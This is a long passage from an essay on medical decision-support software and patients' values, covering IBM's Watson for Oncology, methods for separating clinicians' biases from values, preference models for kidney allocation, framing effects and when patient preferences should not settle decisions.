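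McDougall describes Watson's governing value as maximising lifespan, which is not quite accurate. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without lengthening life, so ranking treatments by disease-free survival can give a different order from ranking them by lifespan. Watson's values also came from the Sloan Kettering doctors. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela note in *Ethics of medical AI* that these doctors largely set the program's standard by feeding it the treatments they preferred. Watson could therefore have picked up their practice style, and nobody looking at the screen could have told how much of a ranking came from trial results and how much from the doctors' habits.

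Watson did let doctors look up each treatment's side effects and the literature on it. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations*, a study of lung cancer patients in China, lists the display of survival rates and the incidence of adverse effects for a selected treatment among the program's advantages. Clara's doctor could have found the 30% and the 5%, but could not have seen that these figures had no effect on the order of the list.

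Values had little to do with Watson's failure. IBM promoted the program by its concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with a panel of experts. Di Nucci and colleagues report that a study from India found agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer, and that a study from Thailand found 83% overall. The Indian study disclosed IBM funding, and the Thai study had IBM employees among its authors. Both counted a case as agreement even if Watson had put the experts' choice in the amber category. Studies in South Korea found agreement of only about 40%, and the hospitals involved decided not to adopt the program. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen also rejected it after a trial, partly because of poor agreement. In 2018 several news outlets reported that IBM's internal documents described "unsafe and incorrect" advice.

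Di Nucci and colleagues object that concordance can't show a program to be better than the experts, since a better program would sometimes disagree with them. Concordance also can't show whether advice suits patients. If the experts would all have given Clara course A without asking about her work, a program that recommends A without asking scores 100%.

The remaining premise is that fixed and hidden values displace the patient's. McDougall thinks a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that discussing them only in reaction to a finished list diminishes the patient's role. People may also come to believe that the computer has worked out the right answer. Di Nucci and colleagues add that IBM made disease-free survival, a contested goal, the default, and that companies have a reason to choose whatever is easiest to measure. They also imagine an oncologist who answers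 a patient's doubts by saying that Watson recommends the treatment, which refers the patient to an authority she can't question. All this is plausible, but none of them measured whether patients who saw Watson's list chose differently from patients who did not, so displacement has not been shown.

### Di Nucci's objections

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci had been less sympathetic in an earlier paper he wrote alone, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, where he accuses McDougall of three mistakes. The first is confusing AI with machine learning. In Di Nucci's usage, AI imitates human abilities, whereas machine learning finds patterns in amounts of data that no human could handle. He argues that Watson only did the latter, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. But most people in the field count machine learning as a branch of AI. More importantly, McDougall's argument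 doesn't depend on the word, because a printed chart that ranked treatments by disease-free survival would also put the wrong one first for Clara.

Di Nucci next complains that McDougall overlooks personalisation, since machine learning could take the diversity of patients' values into account, and could do it better than an overworked oncologist. Di Nucci adds that one version of one company's product proves nothing about what such systems can do. That is true, but it supports McDougall's conclusion, which asks for systems that take patients' values into account. McDougall's reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), rejects the label "techno-apocalyptic" and repeats that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. Di Nucci also passes too quickly from personalised medicine to personal values, because a program could have complete data on Clara's tumour and genes but no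 record that she plays the violin.

Di Nucci's remaining objection is more serious. Watson gave advice, and the doctor and patient made the decision. On this view, respect for autonomy entitles patients to take part in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence for it. Di Nucci adds that the worry about swaying patients is not new, since doctors have always been able to do so by the way they present the options, and an algorithm might even be more neutral. Di Nucci concludes that including the patient's point of view in a program's calculations might instead make its advice opaque and "not purely medical", so that doctor and patient could no longer responsibly rely on it.

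This would be a good reply if Watson had supplied only evidence, such as the 60% and the 55%. But it also ranked the treatments, and no ranking is purely medical. If the ranking doesn't use Clara's w, it uses somebody else's, even if that value is zero. Doctors did this long before computers, including the urologists and radiation oncologists who disagreed about prostate cancer. But a man who gets a second opinion from the other specialty at least gets advice based on different weights. If both specialists consult the same program, their advice may be based on the same weights.

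Di Nucci's argument about opacity is stronger. Suppose a program predicts from Clara's records that she would mind numb hands, and moves course B to the top without showing why. Her doctor may take this to mean that B works better against the cancer. Clara then has a recommendation that suits her but a false belief about her chances. So a program that adjusts its ranking to a patient has to show the probabilities separately from the weights, or it repeats Watson's fault in a new form.

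### Measuring whether a system respects values

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more precise with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh. Decisional autonomy is roughly the ability to make up one's own mind well, and practical autonomy is the ability to act on the result. In their view, the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, a list headed by course A could mislead Clara about which treatment serves her ends. If the trials behind the list had never recorded numbness in the hands, she could know what she wanted and still be unable to find the treatment that offers it.

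They also propose a way to test whether a program such as Watson harms autonomy. Researchers who study decision aids measure value-congruence, the extent to which patients' choices match their values, and could do the same for Watson. A trial could give the program to some patients' doctors but not to others', then compare how many patients in each group received treatment that fits their values. This would test the argument about displacement. It would also answer Di Nucci's point that human advice is often no better, because the comparison is with ordinary care.

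Researchers seem to have calculated the 90.9% match in breast cancer surgery by looking at which goals went with which operation among the same patients, then counting a woman as matched if she had the operation her goals predicted. If surgeons steer many women towards lumpectomy, that steering affects the predictions, and some of the women they steered will count as matched.

A patient's treatment can also match her stated goal because she is misinformed. In *Measuring decision quality*, which tested a questionnaire on breast cancer surgery, only 57% of patients knew that survival is the same after mastectomy as after lumpectomy with radiation. If a woman has her breast removed for peace of mind because she thinks this gives her a better chance of survival, her treatment matches her stated goal, but she has made the same mistake as Frank. The questionnaire therefore measures what patients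 know as well as what they want, and any trial of a program like Watson would need to do the same.

Debrabander and Mertes connect McDougall's proposal with value-sensitive design, an established method for building technology around human values. The method combines conceptual work on which values are at stake, empirical work on the people affected, and technical work on the design. McDougall had criticised it for concentrating on shared values, such as privacy, when patients with the same condition can want opposite things. Debrabander and Mertes think the method can accommodate flexibility. They use Pugh's account to clarify the concept of autonomy and value-congruence as the empirical test, and they treat the ways of making a program flexible as the technical options.

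### What a system should ask the patient for

Even if all three premises are granted, McDougall's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a program could also avoid imposing values by not ranking treatments. It could list the likely results of each and leave the ordering to patient and doctor. For many decisions that may be the better design. It still requires some value judgements, since somebody has to choose which results to list, and a table that omits numb hands is no use to Clara. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* likewise doubts that restricting AI to medical facts would remove the need to justify its output. But a missing row is easier to notice and question than a zero weight inside a ranking. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion: where reasonable patients would choose differently, a program that ranks or recommends treatments should use the patient's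 values to do it.

Frank's case shows that "the patient's values" is still too vague an instruction for a programmer. If a flexible system takes Frank's stated preference as its input, it recommends a stent and so endorses his mistake. It would do better to ask how much he minds the pain, the procedure and the prospect of a heart attack, combine his answers with the correct probabilities, and compare the result with what he said he wanted. Mulley and colleagues observe that patients generally find it easier to say which outcomes they want than which treatment, so Frank is also better able to answer these questions.

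Frank may need help even with those. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* contrasts three models of the consultation. In the informative model, the patient supplies his values. In the interpretative model, the doctor helps him identify them, and in the deliberative model, the two reason about them together. To have Frank rate his pain from 0 to 100 on a screen is to assume that the informative model is enough, but his second thoughts about how much the pain frightens him arose in a conversation.

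Patients also know things that are relevant to the probabilities. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* criticises the debate that McDougall started for treating patients mainly as a source of preferences. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant to argue that patients should be "fellow workers" who help interpret a program's output. Regulators and ethicists use the phrase "human in the loop" for human control over automated decisions. The human is usually a clinician, but the article would include the patient.

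Mulley and colleagues give the example of a patient with early type 2 diabetes and obesity who needs to lose weight. Doctors tend to recommend a long list of changes, but this patient is eager to diet and has never been enthusiastic about exercise. These attitudes are partly preferences, but they are also evidence about which plan will work, and the patient has more of that evidence than anyone else. A program that predicts weight loss from the average patient will overestimate how much this patient would lose on an exercise plan, even if it has carefully recorded how much the patient values being thin.

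Doctors should treat a patient's factual claims differently from his values. If Frank says that a stent will prevent a heart attack, his doctor should check that against trials, like any other factual claim. The doctor can ask Frank whether he has thought through how much the pain bothers him, but has no trial to check his answer against.

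## How to tell a bias from a value

Most medical judgements are harder to divide into facts and values than Frank's beliefs about stents and his fear of pain. A surgeon's advice to operate may rest on a forecast, a habit, a fear of blame or a view about what makes life worth living, and anyone who trains software on such advice must decide which of these to keep. Three tests can help, though their results sometimes conflict.

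Under the accuracy test, which comes from statistics and the psychology of judgement, an influence is a bias if it makes an estimate of fact worse. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for a study of doctors' treatment decisions, defines cognitive bias this way, as a tendency to systematically over- or underestimate the probabilities of outcomes. The test suits estimates such as Ruth's risk, but not weights such as Clara's.

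The endorsement test is whether the person would withdraw the judgement if they were informed, attentive and impartial. It goes back to ideal observer theory in moral philosophy, which Roderick Firth set out in 1951. According to that theory, roughly, an act is wrong if an observer with those qualities would disapprove of it.

The standing test, which comes from medical ethics, is whether a person has authority over the trade-off in question. A patient has that authority over her own treatment and her doctor does not, even if the doctor has thought about it harder. When patients compete for something scarce, such as a kidney, none of them can decide alone who gets it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue that the public has some right to have its values represented, partly because it pays for public hospitals.

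### Four cases

The first case is a surgeon who favours surgery, as most urologists did in the prostate cancer survey described earlier. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, a survey about patients whose prostates had been removed because of cancer, radiation oncologists were on average 27 percentage points more likely than urologists to recommend follow-up radiotherapy for the same findings. The two groups agreed about the most worrying tumours but differed over milder ones. As in the earlier survey, the gap could come from different forecasts, which better data could correct, or from weighing the side effects differently. A clinician's weighting can pass the accuracy test and still fail the standing test, because the patient should decide how much the side effects matter.

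The surgeon's leaning can also fail the endorsement test. *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials* analysed 26 paired recordings of appointments at which surgeons and oncologists invited patients to join a trial. The specialists acknowledged that they didn't know which treatment was better. Yet both groups tended to describe surgery as a cure or the gold standard, and radiotherapy as having a "chance of killing the tumour". They did this unwittingly, so many would probably have chosen other words if they had heard themselves.

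Bias and values are hard to tell apart in records of what patients chose. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* reports that men with prostate cancer who saw a radiation oncologist as well as other doctors were more likely to choose radiation. But a man who already wants radiation has a reason to see a radiation oncologist. An earlier study of 167 patients, which the article cites, concluded that such links probably reflect both patients' preferences and doctors' bias.

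A doctor made cautious by a patient's recent death is a harder case. One family doctor interviewed for *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* described a nurse who came to him with back pain and asked to see an orthopaedic specialist. He took an ECG, found signs of a heart attack and sent her to hospital, where she died. He now admits women with similar symptoms on the slightest suspicion, explaining, "I no longer take any risks, better to admit once too often."

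His caution could have two sources. One is that he may now think heart attacks are more common among such women than he used to, and the accuracy test covers that belief. People tend to overestimate how likely vivid events are because they recall them more easily. One death is very little evidence, and he had caught this heart attack anyway.

Or his estimates may be unchanged and his threshold lower. Suppose he used to admit patients when their chance of a heart attack reached 5% and now admits them at 1%. By the threshold formula, B was 19 times H and is now 99 times H. Relative to a needless admission, he treats a missed heart attack as about five times as serious as he did before the nurse died. Outcome data cannot show that this weighting is wrong. Comparing a record of his estimates with what happened to his patients would show whether his estimates or his threshold had changed.

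This doctor endorses his new caution, at least in an interview, but another doctor might not, so the same reaction can pass the endorsement test for one and fail it for the other. *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons* reports that the surgeons interviewed were wary of overcorrecting after isolated incidents, though they also wanted to notice patterns. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, clinicians reported being more averse to risk, avoiding high-risk cases and doubting their own decisions after a patient's death.

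Who has standing to decide doesn't vary in this way. The burden of a night in hospital and any tests falls mainly on the patient, and some of the family doctors in the referral study regretted sending patients who were then harmed by invasive procedures. So it is mostly for patients to decide how many needless admissions are worth one heart attack caught early, and a doctor can't tell from the nurse's death what his next patient wants.

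The third case is a doctor who thinks life on a ventilator is not worth living. Omar, a hypothetical patient, has a muscle-wasting disease and will soon need a ventilator permanently, but his doctor barely mentions the option. The doctor may be assuming that Omar would be miserable. That assumption is a forecast, and people already living on ventilators can help correct it. The surveys of doctors and of people with disabilities described earlier suggest that such forecasts are often too gloomy.

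But the doctor might know that many people on ventilators are content and still think it no way to live, and he might go on thinking so however much he learned or reflected. His opinion is a value when he plans his own care, and a good reason for him to refuse a ventilator, but it becomes a bias when he advises Omar, because it is no reason to steer Omar away from one.

The last case is Esther, also hypothetical, who refuses blood on religious grounds, as many Jehovah's Witnesses do. She needs an operation and accepts her surgeon's estimate of her risk of dying without a transfusion, so she has made no medical mistake. No trial provides evidence for or against her belief that God forbids transfusions, though somebody could object that this belief is also a claim of fact, and a false one.

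The endorsement test is hard to apply here because the result depends on what "informed" means. An atheist may expect a fully informed Esther to give up her religion, while her fellow believers expect a fully informed surgeon to adopt it. The test is useful only if "informed" means something narrower, such as knowing the medical facts and the alternatives to transfusion. Esther would then stand by her refusal. She also has standing to decide, since the life at risk is her own. A patient's authority has limits, but it normally covers an adult's informed refusal of her own treatment.

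These disagreements suggest first separating the estimates in a judgement from the weights. Accuracy is the right test for the estimates, whoever made them. For the weights, we need to know who has standing before we ask whether that person would endorse them on reflection. Software that tested only for endorsement would keep the family doctor's caution because he sincerely approves of it.

### Predicting what people would endorse

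Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, both philosophers, propose that software could predict what a person would decide if they were perfectly informed, attentive and impartial, which nobody can observe directly. Their test case is the kidney transplant, for which roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

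The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and a study in 1976 supported him. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea of correcting public opinion from him, and want to find out how people would distribute kidneys without ignorance, confusion or bias. They would treat the answer as evidence of what is right, not as morally correct by definition.

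Programmers could write moral principles into the software, but they would have to choose among principles that people dispute. They could instead let a program find patterns in thousands of moral stories, but this takes a lot of data and may produce judgements without recognisable reasons. The proposed method is a compromise in which people name the features that matter and the program learns how much weight each person gives them.

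Researchers begin by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They tidy up the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and show the list to new participants. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance.

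Almost all participants would take into account urgency, time on the waiting list, the transplant's chance of success, age, current health, and life expectancy and quality of life afterwards. Most would also consider smoking and the abuse of alcohol or drugs, whether before or after the diagnosis. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give no percentages, and they warn that another sample might answer differently.

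People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The next step is therefore to put features in conflict. One patient might gain more years of life, for example, while the other has more children, and the participant chooses between them or flips a coin. A model then infers the weights from many such choices. Later studies by Sinnott-Armstrong's group often use the Bradley–Terry model, which for two features is

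ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = w₁ × (A's years gained − B's) + w₂ × (A's children − B's)

Suppose a participant's choices imply weights of 0.1 for each year of life and 0.6 for each child. If patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B, but B has one more child than A, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the participant has about a 60% chance of choosing A. If B has two more children than A, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the chance of choosing A falls to 45%.

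Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used more flexible models on two sets of survey data and correctly predicted 89–92% of the individual choices held back for testing. A single model for the whole group predicted 87–92%, so fitting a separate model to each person improved accuracy only slightly. Most of the pairs combined features at random, and many were probably easy choices on which nearly everyone agreed. High accuracy on those is weak evidence that the models would predict the hard cases, where a surgeon would most want help.

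The remaining step is to correct the model. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers would vary how much information participants have and see how their judgements change. To measure confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether the weights change. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race and religion, then check whether the model still favours one group. The corrected model would predict what each participant would say without these faults.

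The surgeon at 3 a.m. could then compare his choice with the prediction of a model trained on his earlier judgements. If they agreed, he could be more confident. If they differed, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague, but the decision would remain his. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that they had not tested all of these corrections and that their suggestions for measuring ignorance and confusion are rough.

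In this example, the model improves the surgeon's judgements, but nobody asks whether his values should determine who gets the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that experts' values often differ from those of the local community. They also propose a model of the public's corrected judgements, which they call "artificial improved democracy", and the values in that model have a better claim to determine who gets the kidney.

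### Asking the same people again

The method assumes that people have settled judgements for the model to learn. Much of the evidence against this assumption comes from Sinnott-Armstrong's own group. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another, all of whom had answered at least 300 questions.

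When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people also agreed with themselves about 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs in the larger study, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report a range of 10–18% for contested pairs across both studies. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six repeated pairs the same way every time.

In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work. A received 52.9% of the choices. Because the majority was so narrow and people changed their minds so often, B might have received the majority on another day.

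People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. On the contested pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Some may have been indifferent. But answers to these close calls are also the most useful for estimating a person's weights, so their low reliability is a problem for the model.

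Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so they had far more data and less random error. A simulated participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6% when modelled one session at a time. People seem to change how they decide, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

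A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), confirmed the basic finding. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and found that they changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Participants in all these studies were members of the public with nothing at stake, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

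### What people say about their reasons

Interviews give some idea of the reasons behind the choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain how they would allocate kidneys. Two of the pairs discussed were among those contested in Boerstler and colleagues' work, and participants were again divided, 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

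Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One saw no difference between having one child and having two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A model that adds 0.6 for every child would misrepresent the first person, however many choices it learned from.

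Four participants changed their minds during the conversation. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their judgements, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients. The numbers are small and the sample doesn't represent the population, but these cases show that people can change an answer because they have thought about it.

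The interviews also partly support the ideal-observer method. A few participants suspected that they were biased, for instance towards patients with children because they were parents too, and hoped that AI could be more objective. They were applying the endorsement test to their own judgements and finding fault with them. Most of the 20 participants thought AI could help allocate kidneys, though 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight.

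### Can anyone verify a corrected judgement?

Researchers can't check a corrected judgement against an ideal observer's, as they could check a weather forecast against the next day's weather. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can answer that researchers can check each correction separately. If a participant changes her mind on learning a new fact, and agrees that the fact is relevant, she should also agree that her later judgement is better. This answer is convincing for corrections of ignorance.

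The proposed test works less well for confusion. Suppose a participant gives weight to a patient's children when she knows the patient's age, but not when she doesn't. The test might count this as confusion caused by too many features. But two of the interviewees said that children should count only if they, or the patient, are young, which is a coherent view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion and sensitivity to context may be hard to tell apart.

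Changes over time raise the same problem. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first seven sessions and patient B in the last three. If the change is noise, her real judgement is probably A, but if she has changed her mind, it is B. In the follow-up study with 404 participants, many relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be told apart from a record of choices alone, because it doesn't include the reasons.

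If a system shows people a corrected judgement and asks whether they accept it, they may agree only out of deference to the software. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's kidney decisions varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. A corrected model is therefore more useful as a prompt for the surgeon to think again than as proof of what he really believes.

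### Excluded features that return

Even if everyone agrees that race should not count, leaving it out of a model doesn't remove its influence. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that postal codes correlate with race and wealth, so a model that uses them may favour the same people as before. They propose comparing the chances of a black patient and a white patient whose other features are the same, and correcting for any difference. Somebody must therefore record race, even though the model must not use it to rank patients.

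The result of a comparison with "other features being equal" depends on which features are held equal. If a model never receives patients' race, it will give the same output for a black patient and a white patient who match on every feature it does receive, including postal code, so the comparison will find no bias. To find any, researchers have to let postal codes differ and hold only the legitimate features equal, which requires them to decide which features are legitimate.

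That decision can be hard even for features that nearly everyone accepts. Patients with better access to doctors may get an earlier diagnosis and join the waiting list sooner, so time on the list partly reflects privilege. Some interviewees had similar worries about criminal records, which may reflect biases in society, and about obesity, which can be linked to poverty. But obesity can also affect how well a transplant goes, so leaving it out may be fairer but might make the predictions less accurate.

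One response is to ask people about outcomes instead of patients' features. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking which patient should come first confuses means with ends. A person who prefers the younger patient may care about age itself or may only be using it to guess who will live longer. Their participants instead compared the outcomes of whole allocation systems, such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity, answering about 40 questions each.

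A computer then searched for the policy that best served the participants' combined values. By that measure, the current US policy for hearts achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. The design separates estimates from weights, as the accuracy and standing tests require, by taking the goals from people and using data to work out how to meet them. The design alone doesn't keep out correlated features, because anything that predicts survival can help a policy save lives, so equity has to be one of the goals, with enough weight to affect which policy is chosen.

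### Prejudices that survive reflection

Some moral views are hard to express as a preference about results. Several interviewees thought past drinking or smoking should count against a patient, whether or not it affects the transplant, because people are responsible for what they do. This view can't be expressed if none of the available results reflects what patients deserve. Omitting it is a loss only if it is a value rather than a prejudice against drinkers.

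*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared people's answers with those of 12 language models in kidney allocation cases where one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. People and models rated patients' responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models usually chose at random and judged it unfair to decide by behaviour. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring their allocations closer to people's. Neither people nor the models made an obvious factual error, and there is no reason to treat the models as ideal observers.

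The endorsement test can't separate a bias from a value either, because many people would presumably stand by their answer after reflection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards, not to impose outside ones. This is respectful, but it leaves no way to reject a prejudice that people would keep. Requiring impartiality doesn't help much, since the method relies largely on the same public to say which features an impartial judge would ignore. In a town where most people thought religion should count, researchers could follow every step and still build a model that gave believers priority.

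Standing doesn't solve this problem by itself. The public may have authority to decide how to weigh urgency against years of life, but not to give equally sick people unequal care because of their religion. Such a rule would violate justice, one of the four principles of medical ethics, even if the public voted for it unanimously. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow for this when they say that there are grounds for excluding race and religion besides the agreement they found. Drinking is a harder case, because people who agree that equals deserve equal treatment still disagree about whether a patient who drank and one who did not are equals.

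## When a patient's preference should not settle the decision

If patients have authority over their own treatment, a system may seem obliged to recommend whatever they ask for. German law comes close to this on assisted suicide. According to *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide*, the Federal Constitutional Court decriminalised assisted suicide services in 2020 on the basis of the individual's will alone, regardless of age or illness. Supporters think this avoids the indirect paternalism of making people first convince somebody else that they suffer enough.

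Even so, help with dying in Germany is given voluntarily, mostly by right-to-die organisations. In the UK, patients may refuse treatment but generally can't demand it, according to *An Ethical Reflection on Assisted Dying, Inequity Within Palliative Medicine Services*. Esther's refusal of blood only requires her surgeon not to transfuse her, whereas a demand for treatment requires somebody to provide it and usually somebody to pay for it. There is therefore a stronger case for treating a refusal as final, but a refusal can still be based on a mistake.

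### False beliefs

*He warned about the dangers of AI* (The Star, 2026) describes Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often grows slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist advised him to start treatment. Joe came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the cancer turns aggressive, and that the treatment would make it worse. His blood tests and scans showed no sign of the transformation.

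Joe's evidence included a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. His son Ben sent the report to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them couldn't recognise his own study in the summary, and both urged Joe to listen to his oncologist. Joe refused treatment until his health was failing. By then he was too frail to tolerate much of it, and he died in December 2025.

Joe refused the drugs because he thought they would shorten his life. If he was wrong, his refusal worked against his own goal, just as Frank's wish for a stent worked against Frank's.

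But the mistake may not have been the only reason for the refusal. In *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), Ben writes that Joe feared spending time in hospital and might have found other research to justify a refusal. That fear could have remained however well the mistake was corrected. A doctor can find out by correcting the belief and asking again. If a capable patient still refuses, the doctor has to accept it.

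Sometimes the doctor is mistaken. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the patient advocate Dave deBronkart, who often hears of AI identifying symptoms that distinguish a rare condition from a common one. So a system should not treat disagreement with the doctor as proof of error.

### Choices that change with the wording

A patient can have all the facts right and still choose differently depending on their wording. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation.

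Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that people's choices between surgery and radiation depended on whether they read the outcomes as survival or as deaths. In the survival version, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality version gave the same figures as deaths, so 10 of 100 people die during surgery or recovery and none die during radiation. In the survival version 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

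The wording seems to have determined the choice for about a quarter of these people, so a system that followed their answers would in effect let whoever wrote the question decide. The other three-quarters probably did have a preference. If the mortality wording only ever moved people towards radiation, 18% would have chosen radiation and 56% surgery under either wording. Letting the doctor decide would not solve the problem, because the wording changed doctors' choices too.

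Showing both survival and death figures may not be neutral, even though it seems fairer. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both sets of figures, or only survival, leaned more towards surgery than people who saw only deaths. Asking the patient about the trade-off itself may help more. Radiation spares 10 people in 100 an early death, and surgery leaves 12 more alive after five years. If she knows which of these matters more to her, the system has a firmer basis for representing her preference. If her answers still change with the wording, the system should show her this.

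### Low expectations

Iris, a hypothetical widow, is housebound and sees almost nobody, but tells a home-care assessor that she needs no visitors. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* describes how isolated people can get used to isolation and feel no need for company, and how severely ill patients may call their health fine because they have lowered their standards. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, where, in the words of *Adaptation and illness severity*, "what you want is influenced by what you get".

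That article lists three reasons philosophers and economists give for discounting adaptive preferences: they are irrational, they undermine autonomy, and counting them distributes resources unjustly. The first reason is weak, because it is often sensible to stop wanting what one can't have. The economist Amartya Sen's argument about justice is much better. A program that allotted home care by how much people said they wanted would take hours from Iris and give them to someone who had learned to expect more.

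A doctor could misuse the same theory to dismiss a wheelchair user who says her life is good. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* offers a way to avoid this by holding that contentment matters, but that a contented person may still have a claim to more. Iris's low expectations are therefore a reason to make her a real offer of visits, perhaps with a trial, but not to override her choice if she turns it down.

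This answer is harder to accept when the choice is irreversible. *Medical Assistance in Dying*, a review of Canadian news coverage, describes a dispute over a rule that limited assisted dying to people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. The plaintiffs in a Quebec case called the rule paternalistic towards disabled people, while critics of wider access feared it would endanger vulnerable people. Suppose a disabled woman asks to die because she can't get enough help at home. If having that help would make her want to live, somebody should offer it before acting on her request. But if nobody does, refusing her request takes away her choice and still leaves her without the help she needs.

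### Asking for a doctor of a particular race

*Dealing with Racist Patients* (Paul-Emile, Smith and colleagues, 2016) begins with a 77-year-old white man with heart failure who arrives at an emergency department at 3 a.m., feverish and short of breath, and rejects a black physician with an insult. He may be seriously ill, but she can't treat him against his will. Paul-Emile and colleagues would decide such cases based on the patient's medical condition, his capacity to make decisions, his reasons, the options for responding and the effect on the physician.

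A patient has authority over what happens to his own body, but not over another person's working conditions. *Racial Discrimination from Patients* criticises hospitals' habit of simply finding another doctor when a patient rejects one because of race, which leaves the insulted doctor to bear the burden. But some patients have better reasons for requesting a doctor of a particular race. In focus groups for *Teaching anti-racism at the bedside*, many patients preferred a doctor of their own race, and one explained that she had to choose her words with a doctor who wasn't black.

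*Navigating discriminatory requests and refusals of healthcare workers* (Barned, Nwafor and Heesters, 2025) describes a flow chart that a Toronto hospital network uses for both kinds of request. A manager takes over the conversation, to spare the clinician, and first establishes whether the patient needs urgent care and has the capacity to refuse it. The manager then asks about religious, cultural or trauma-related reasons, whether the patient objects only to a trainee, and whether the request breaches Ontario's Human Rights Code. The manager also considers whether the request comes from the patient or a relative, and whether the clinician is willing to continue. Barned and colleagues warn that a religious or trauma-related reason can contain prejudice too. Booking software that let patients filter doctors by race would skip all these checks, so it should pass such requests to a person.

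### Treatment that cannot work

Leon, another hypothetical patient, has a cancer that has grown through three courses of chemotherapy, and he demands a fourth. If a fourth course can't help him, B in the threshold formula is zero and the threshold H / (H + B) is 100%. Unless the treatment were harmless, it would then be unjustified regardless of the probability of disease or anyone's view of how bad the side effects are.

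Doctors may also call a treatment futile when they mean that it rarely works. Suppose the fourth course has a 2% chance of giving Leon another year. It is worth having if, to him, gaining the year would be more than 49 times as good as a failed course would be bad. Most people might disagree with him, but the judgement is about his own life, and calling the course "futile" would present his doctor's value judgement as a fact. So a system should report the 2% chance and use "futile" only for treatments that can't achieve what the patient wants from them. This doesn't settle whether others must provide or pay for a treatment with a 2% chance of working.

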